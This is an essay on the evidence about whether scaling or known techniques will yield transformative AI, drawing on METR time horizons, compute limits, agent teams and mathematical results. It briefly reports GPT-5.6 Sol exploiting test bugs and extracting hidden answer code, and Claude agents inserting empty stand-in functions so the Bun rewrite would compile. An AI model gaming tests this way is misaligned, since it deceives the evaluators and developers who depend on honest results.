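METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The human time at which that chance is 50 per cent is the agent's *50 per cent time horizon*. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour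 horizon can succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these more recent values from METR's data, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

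| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Its latest fit for the period since 2023 gives about 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year. Starting from Mythos Preview's horizon, they would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in autumn 2028, or at the end of 2029 with the older seven-month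 doubling time.

Some of the change came from the choice of tasks. METR's old task set had given a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. The new set lowered the estimated horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, and both revisions made the trend line steeper.

The task set is also running out of hard tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded from the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 that the acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

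Cheating has since made the measurements less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The published trend therefore effectively ends in April 2026 and doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after that.

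The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success inside two developers. His figures were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he derived from benchmark scores were 33 to 41 times longer. This is partly because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. Even allowing for that, the gap is at least threefold, and Naam thinks it is growing.

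METR's time horizon is good evidence that AI systems can handle much longer programming tasks than they could two years ago. But METR has no tasks that take months, where continual learning would matter most, so the time horizon is weak evidence about those.

### An extrapolation that flattened

Progress looks very different on a test with a maximum score. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) predicted how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, would rise with training compute. He used the model-size exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues in an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve reaches 90 per cent, which Shukla treats as a stand-in for AGI, at about 10²⁵ operations. Reaching 95 per cent takes 5.6 times as much compute. He concluded that scale alone was no longer the way to AGI.

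The 90 per cent figure was hardly a forecast, because Shukla's curve reaches it at the training compute of Claude 4.1, one of the models he used to draw the curve. He put that compute at about 10²⁵ operations. Developers have since gone well past the compute he specified for 95 per cent. They rarely publish their training compute, but a rough outside estimate based on Anthropic's chip supply puts Claude Mythos Preview at about 10²⁷ operations, 18 times what he specified for 95 per cent. On his curve, a model of that size would gain almost nothing from more compute.

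On METR's tasks, however, the best time horizon more than tripled between November 2025 and April 2026. Any score capped at 100 per cent has to flatten eventually, and the flattening reflects the limit of the test, whether or not the models are still improving. The result also undermines the use of 90 per cent as a proxy for AGI, because a model can answer nearly all the questions and still not learn from a year on the job.

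Another weakness of Shukla's calculation as evidence about scaling is that it places models from different years on a single compute axis, although the later ones had better data and post-training. He notes that some early models did better than the curve predicts and attributes this to innovations in architecture or data. The same explanation could apply to any of the models, including the two that anchor the curve.

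### How far the inputs can grow

Even if returns to scale hold up, developers can only use the compute they can build and pay for. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production and then data.

If the largest runs of 2026 use about 10²⁷ operations, reaching Epoch AI's figure by 2030 would take a 200-fold increase, or a little under fourfold a year. That is slower than the roughly fivefold annual growth between 2020 and 2024. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 200 times the compute would cut the reducible error by about 61 per cent. Scaling alone therefore has substantial but limited room to continue before 2030.

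**Chips and power.** The largest training clusters grew from about 24,000 chips in 2022 to 100,000 in 2024, and plans for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, called for 400,000 in 2026. Since each new generation of chips is also faster, total computing speed would rise about 140-fold over the four years. Another increase like the one from 2024 to 2026 would need a system that draws around 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Developers might build one between 2028 and 2030.

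If the largest training run now costs $500 million, 200 times the compute would cost $100 billion at constant prices, an enormous but conceivable sum for the companies that train these models. A second 200-fold increase would cost $20 trillion. Cheaper chips will reduce both figures, but not by enough to let spending grow at this pace far into the 2030s. Revenue helps pay for the next few years of scaling. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

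**Data.** The indexed web holds about 30 times as much text as developers used to pretrain a model like GPT-4. In the Chinchilla formula, the optimal dataset size grows roughly with the square root of compute, so 30 times the text would support about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute. This calculation treats all text as equally useful, but developers used the best text first. They can also generate synthetic data with existing models or let models practise on tasks. Progress would then depend less on how much text exists and more on how well reinforcement learning scales.

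A forecaster who thinks scaling has a high probability of producing human-level AI by 2040 should expect most of the growth in compute to come early. If scaling hasn't succeeded by the early 2030s, each later year will add less to the probability than earlier years did.

### Returns to reinforcement learning and pretraining

In October 2025 Ord used the few charts that OpenAI had published about its reasoning models to estimate how their scores improve with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each of the two charts for o1 covers roughly a hundredfold range. With 100 times the inference compute, o1's score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the reinforcement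 learning. In a later chart that extends to o3, the score rose from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which fits this estimate.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that the same gain would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since reinforcement learning takes twice as many factors of ten as inference, Ord estimated that it would need a million times more compute for that gain.

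Reinforcement learning had still been cheap to scale up, because developers started with so little of it. If it makes up 1 per cent of the cost of training, using ten times as much adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Increasing Grok 4's reinforcement learning another million-fold would take five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that developers would have to rely on inference compute, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

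Ord's critics replied that his evidence was thin. The xAI chart has no numbers, and much of the argument rests on one company's results in one maths competition. They also questioned whether the exchange rate is fixed. Khatri and colleagues found in 2025 that simple reinforcement-learning methods plateau, while a more careful combination of methods improves predictably with compute. If so, Ord measured how efficient the methods of 2024 and 2025 were. But under the freeze-date rule, this reply supports the scaling scenario only if developers were already using the better methods in December 2026.

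The other dispute was about pretraining, which Ord believed had stalled. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was larger than GPT-4 but impressed people much less, and OpenAI soon withdrew it. Critics of Ord's view pointed out that GPT-4.5 used only 10 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had used 100 times as much as their predecessors. A smaller increase, they argued, should bring a smaller gain. GPT-4.5 also lacked the reasoning training that OpenAI gave its other models at the time, so users were comparing it with smaller models that had this training.

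Mythos Preview suggests that the critics were at least partly right. According to leaked information, it belongs to a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than the Opus models, and its time horizon was the longest METR had measured. Larger-scale pretraining apparently still improves models. The size of the jump is harder to interpret. If Anthropic increased its training compute unusually fast for this model, later models will improve more slowly as compute growth returns to its usual rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, similarly predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending.

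So far, Ord's argument has described costs better than it has predicted a slowdown. Horizons kept growing for at least six months after he published it. But he never claimed that reinforcement learning was the only source of progress, and larger models, longer reasoning and new techniques could all have contributed.

### The attribution problem

Developers kept changing their methods while they increased compute, so no part of the record since 2019 shows the effect of scaling alone. A straight line fits the results equally well whether compute or new techniques caused most of the improvement.

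How much progress would slow without new techniques depends on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from them. Suppose that developers use five times as much compute each year, and that better techniques make each unit of compute go three times as far. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Suppose also that this growth produces METR's doubling time of 129 days. If developers stopped adding techniques but kept adding compute, the doubling time would lengthen to about 217 days. If compute instead grew threefold and techniques contributed fivefold, the current trend would look the same, but without new techniques the doubling time would lengthen to about 318 days.

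Statistical analysis can locate a change in the trend without identifying its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including METR's time horizon. Two straight lines described the trend best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. But developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more inference compute within the same few months, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

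The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mainly of programming and maths, where a program can check the answers. This pattern fits the view that a particular technique produced the acceleration, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

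In this case, the credit may not divide neatly between reinforcement learning and inference compute. Ord found that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching models to make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer than before. The extra inference compute would have achieved little without this training, which would have been much less useful without the compute.

Even with access to a developer's private data, it is hard to separate AI's contribution to faster research from that of compute. METR examined Anthropic's records and estimated that AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in the company's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more compute for their experiments. Once he included the growth in compute, AI's share fell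 below half. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily determine which estimate is right.

A trend doesn't show where it will end, even if it has one known cause. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The data therefore can't rule out a ceiling just above the abilities of present models.

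Past techniques are now part of the recipe being scaled, so their role in earlier progress doesn't automatically count against the scaling scenario. But whether progress would continue at the same rate without further new techniques has not been tested. A forecaster who extends METR's trend line to estimate *s* is assuming that compute alone can replace the contribution that new techniques have made every year since 2019.

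## Experiments that separate known techniques from scale

Past model releases combined more compute with new techniques, but an experiment can separate their effects. Researchers hold the model or the compute fixed, add a technique and measure the change. *AutoSwarm* (2026), for example, describes a harness that divides long programming jobs among several agents. The harness was tested with three language models and raised the share of tasks they completed by 10, 12.5 and 15 percentage points. Nobody retrained the models, so bigger training runs can't explain the gains. Extra inference compute might explain them, because several agents usually generate more text than a single agent.

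In a stricter test, researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new one, using the same amount of compute for each. Every comparison takes at least two training runs, so researchers nearly always use models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts the improvements from different techniques into a common unit. This unit, *compute-equivalent gain*, is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. A forecaster can use it to estimate how much scaling a technique could replace, which they couldn't do knowing only that the technique gave a 10-point improvement.

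Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 40 per cent on a test, and a model trained in the same way with 10²⁶ operations scores 55 per cent. A new technique raises the smaller model's score to 49 per cent, three-fifths of the way to the larger model's score. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the smaller model would have needed 10^0.6 times as much compute to reach that score without the technique, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 4.

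How much compute a technique is worth depends heavily on the test. Where ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same 9-point improvement is worth 10^1.8, or about 63, times the compute. Techniques therefore look most valuable on tests where scale helps least. If models without the technique can't reach 49 per cent at any size, the gain has no finite compute equivalent, which would be the clearest experimental sign that scaling isn't enough.

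When the gain is finite, scale could in principle replace the technique if developers can afford enough compute. They may be able to increase training compute about 200-fold by 2030, which is more than enough to replace a technique with a gain of 10. Three such techniques would have a combined gain of 1,000 if their effects multiply, and scaling alone couldn't match that by 2030.

Davidson and colleagues used published results to calculate the gains from methods that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts, access to tools and picking the best of several answers. Most methods improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training run. Developers have since built most of these methods into leading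 systems, so forecasters can't count on the same gains again.

### Where algorithmic progress came from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly better methods reduced the compute needed for pretraining. They fitted a modified scaling law to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

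This was a statistical estimate, and the models in the data differed in many ways at once. The earlier work implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by experiment. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others, estimated from the literature, contributed a further factor of less than ten, so the total gain was less than 100-fold.

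Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest when they trained models of several sizes. The transformer's error fell faster with compute than that of the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Many other innovations gave roughly the same gain at every size. By extrapolating the transformer's growing advantage to large models, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. For small models, methods had improved far more slowly than people had assumed.

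An invented example shows how a gain can grow with compute. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some small amount of compute. Above that point, error is proportional to compute to the power −0.10 with the old method and −0.15 with the new one. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 at 100 times the starting compute, and of 100 at 10,000 times. A laboratory that compared the methods only at the starting point would see no advantage in the new one.

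Gains like this are hard to assign to just one of the first two scenarios, because they depend on both the technique and the compute. The transformer was worth little in a tiny model, and the compute of the 2020s would have achieved much less with LSTMs. If we freeze the recipe, the transformer's future gains count as scaling because leading systems already use it, but past gains are still hard to divide. If some of the efficiency that forecasters credit to new techniques really came from scaling up an old one, progress would slow less without new techniques than a simple division between compute and techniques implies. The scaling scenario would then be somewhat more likely.

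A published method that looks useless in a small model might matter a great deal in a large one, which would make the known-technique scenario more likely. A method's benefit could equally shrink as models grow. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a comparison of 260 configurations of agents found that the gain from coordinating them shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. A small experiment can't show whether a technique's benefit will grow or shrink unless researchers repeat it at several sizes.

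### ARC-AGI-3 and memory

ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, so a system has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Before the launch, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system's score depends on how far it gets and how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

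People can solve every game, but a typical person scores well below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent. Its researchers blamed the standard harness, which wiped the model's reasoning after every move. It also deleted the oldest parts of the record of past moves and notes once that record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth as much output.

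ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison for the newer model, on games that are not public. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Costs are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning kept | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
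| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More reasoning helped a great deal under the standard harness, but it didn't make up for lost memory. The model did better at the lowest reasoning setting with its past context preserved than at the highest setting without it, and it cost less to run. Oddly, under the standard harness it also did better with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately puts more into the notes it keeps. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

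Better models also made a large difference. Under the standard harness, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the same handicap. It wrote unusually precise notes, using its own shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. So developers had been closing the gap by improving both harnesses and models, although the scores don't show how much of the models' improvement came from scale rather than new training methods.

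An older model may have needed only a better harness. Strands Agents, which develops harnesses, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness and 30.16 per cent without it. The two scores may come from different sets of games, so the size of the difference is less certain than it is for GPT-6 Astra.

The results on memory within a single game support the scaling scenario more than the known-technique scenario. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so they were part of the recipe, and the gap came from the test conditions. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the harness that retains the model's reasoning gives a fairer comparison with them.

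ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to succeed with the standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down. Knowing what to write down may matter more for learning on the job than the near-perfect score does. A year of work won't fit into a model's context, so by December the model will have most of what it worked out in March only as notes or summaries. A game is also too short to show whether a model can build a skill over months.

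### Many agents in parallel

Developers can also use inference compute to run many copies of a model at once. Adding copies to an existing harness counts as scaling, so how much it helps is direct evidence about *s*. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Earlier controlled comparisons had given little reason to expect much from teams of AI agents. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that a single agent with the same compute as a team almost always did at least as well. Agents lose information when they hand work to each other, although teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted. Google and MIT researchers ran 180 experiments with equal token budgets, which limit how much text the agents can process. The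 Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports that teamwork improved results by 81 per cent on financial analysis, where agents could study separate parts, but cut them by 39 to 70 per cent on planning in Minecraft, where each step changes what the next one can use.

Teams of agents may have improved since then. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents.

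The simplest way to use many agents is to let them work separately and keep the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, explain why this has diminishing returns. If the agents' scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* scores is about μ + σ√(2 ln *N*) when *N* is large. The logarithm and the square root both slow the growth. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.8. If these scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 agents should score about 70, the best of 100 about 82, the best of 1,000 about 90 and the best of 10,000 about 98. The gain from each tenfold increase in agents falls from 18 points for the first to 7 for the fourth.

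Letting agents share their findings raises the average score instead. Across 12 tasks, each lasting 12 hours, ten teams of ten scored 27 per cent higher on average than 100 agents working alone. On a task of turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 and the best lone agent 19.0. But on all four tasks where the researchers increased a single team from 64 to 100 agents, its score fell. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 on each of those tasks, by 8 to 30 per cent. The organisation of the agents can therefore matter as much as their number.

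In October 2026 Naam argued that parallel agents face some of the steepest diminishing returns in AI. He accepts that they solve many problems faster, but doubts that they do much to solve harder ones. In his comparison, doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows as their number to the power 0.1. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, though he concedes that there is less of it than he would like.

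Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support him. Anthropic ran between 1 and 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, and Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from 1 to 10. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

The largest published experiment also fits his view fairly well, though Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) draw a more hopeful conclusion from it in *Agensh*. They gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch, without internet access. Across five programs, the share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 28.8 per cent with 128. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, it rose from 33.9 to 50.9 per cent with 128 agents and reached 55.1 per cent with 1,024. Each doubling added about 2.4 points on average up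 to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that. Zhan and colleagues call the number of agents a new scaling dimension, and the score was still rising at 1,024. But the teams had only six hours, so the gains may partly reflect speed.

The best evidence against Naam is that some teams of agents solve problems that lone agents don't. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on ARC-AGI-3, with some sharing a log of findings and others working separately. Five communicating agents completed 8.0 per cent of games, against 2.2 per cent for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team took 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens, so the advantage wasn't just extra compute. In one game, all 64 attempts by lone agents failed, while teams of five succeeded 65 per cent of the time.

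That advantage came from only four of the 25 games, and teams did worse than separate agents when compute was scarce. Even the best teams scored far below what GPT-6 Astra later achieved alone. Brown similarly gave the multi-agent method less than 10 per cent of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. He said OpenAI had no evidence that it needed 10,000 agents, since it hadn't tried the problem with 1,000.

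Toby Ord's estimate looks more favourable to large teams than Naam's, but the two mostly measure different things. Ord estimates how much sooner a team finishes a task it can do, while Naam asks which tasks become possible. Ord calculates that the useful work of a GPT-5.6 Sol swarm grows as the number of agents to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, much as economists find for human teams. At a power of 0.6, 100 agents do the work of about 16, and 10,000 do the work of about 250.

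In research the two can overlap, because a team that runs experiments sooner can also build its next model sooner. Epoch AI adds that people's ability to use many researchers at once isn't fixed, so forecasters need to know how quickly technology improves it. For now, the evidence suggests that larger teams contribute modestly to *s*. Most of the gain comes from the first ten or so agents, and developers have already achieved it.

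### From tests to open-ended work

Almost all of these experiments had a program that could score the results. Keeping the best of 100 attempts works only if someone can tell which one is best. In the machine-learning example, the best of 100 agents would score about 82, but picking an attempt at random would give 52 on average. A company choosing among 100 business plans is much closer to picking at random. Park and colleagues similarly found that two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones on a set of command-line tasks where agents couldn't reliably judge their partial solutions.

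ARC Prize is equally cautious about its own test. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas a scientist or manager often has to decide what the goal should be. A technique that closes a gap in such games might also close it in other work, but only tests on work whose rules and goals are less clearly defined can establish that.

Testing techniques one at a time also leaves most combinations untested. Twenty published techniques form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and their individual gains don't predict how well they work together. Two methods that fix the same fault may add little to each other. Others are useful mainly in combination, as reinforcement learning and long written reasoning turned out to be. Some combinations may help only in very large models, and no developer can afford more than a few training runs at that scale. One clear success can therefore greatly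 raise *k*, the probability that scaling plus known techniques will suffice, while a series of failures in small models should lower it only slightly.

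## What systems in use show

Most controlled experiments use small models or neatly defined tasks. Systems in use work on real problems with full budgets, so they are better evidence of what current methods can do. It is harder to tell from them why those methods work, because the model, the harness and the amount of human help all vary at once. Companies also announce successes more readily than failures.

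### Mathematical proofs

The most striking results are in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 through 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

The most famous of them is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with internal Claude models. His proof includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The organisations behind Lean and its library of proven results said in a joint statement that they have "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*).

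OpenAI had released a much larger batch of 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (thezvi, 2026), a single unreleased model produced them, mostly from one prompt, with about three hours of computing per solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of each result at $100 to $1,000, which is too little to pay for anything like the 10,000 agents OpenAI had used on the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier.

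Most attempts failed, though. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, which is 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that showcase results are no substitute for a systematic study. Their test gives every system the same 68 open problems, chosen from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent.

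Solving 6 per cent of the open problems attempted would be a respectable record for a mathematician. Such a low rate is also useful in an AI system if a computer can check its proofs, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and a developer can try thousands of problems and keep the proofs that pass. The same success rate would be useless for work such as preparing tax returns.

The proofs are also relevant to the argument that models only recombine ideas they have read. Only a fifth of the AI results on djbinder's top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples would be the least impressive kind of result, since a machine can sometimes find one by searching through many cases. Leech and colleagues found that they made up 21 per cent of OpenAI's October batch.

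Much of what the models did was recombine existing ideas, and this achieved a lot. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used in several papers, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considers unrelated. Another paper in the batch proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari commented that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis.

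Some steps look less like recombination. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and found where to apply them. Claude then made a long series of suggestions that astonished him. Amnon Shashua says in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that the tools Claude used to prove VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, would never have occurred to a human mathematician. Shashua runs an AI start-up that works on similar problems, so he benefits if the field looks impressive.

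These results weaken the claim that recombination cannot reach expert level. They do not settle Tsvi's harder question of whether a model can produce concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, because people had posed the problems and defined the terms. The methods behind the proofs were in leading systems before December 2026, so they belong to the present recipe, which no longer needs anything new to prove hard theorems.

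### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is a useful test of whether the progress extends beyond mathematics. Whereas a proof is right or wrong as soon as someone writes it down, a forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence and wait for the outcome.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In its spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and a team of ten professionals answered 99 of them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that on questions from May to August the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring but had been 20 points a year before that.

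Bots have also caught up with people in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists the ranks of one or two bots from each season: 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026.

A third comparison, between AI and superforecasters, is more doubtful. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably matched these people, who have long records of exceptional accuracy. *The copier line* objects that some of the benchmark's questions come with a market price, which a forecaster could copy. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none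 demonstrably beat it. On those questions, parity may show only that neither AI nor superforecasters can improve on the market price.

Newer models probably explain part of the rise, but harnesses matter as well. In Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, 39 developers described how they built their bots for the autumn 2025 contest. Metaculus compared their answers with the final rankings and concluded that harness design matters much more once everyone uses a leading model. This slightly favours the known-technique scenario, since published ways of organising research and combining estimates can add to what a model does alone. But 29 of the 39 had won prizes, and developers who build better harnesses may also do other things better.

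### Rewriting software and releasing it

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it into another programming language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the old program had 535,496 lines. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, and after 11 days the new version passed every test on all six types of computer Bun supports. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

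Sumner planned and supervised the work. He spent about three hours agreeing translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then started on the other 1,445. Whenever a copy of Claude wrote code, at least two other copies reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to find faults. When Sumner asked the agents to make the program compile, some replaced the broken functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The developer Willison (2026) admired this engineering as much as the result.

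The work was also unusually easy to verify, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests contained more than a million individual checks. Even so, 19 known faults got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One appeared only in the version that users run, not in the developers' version.

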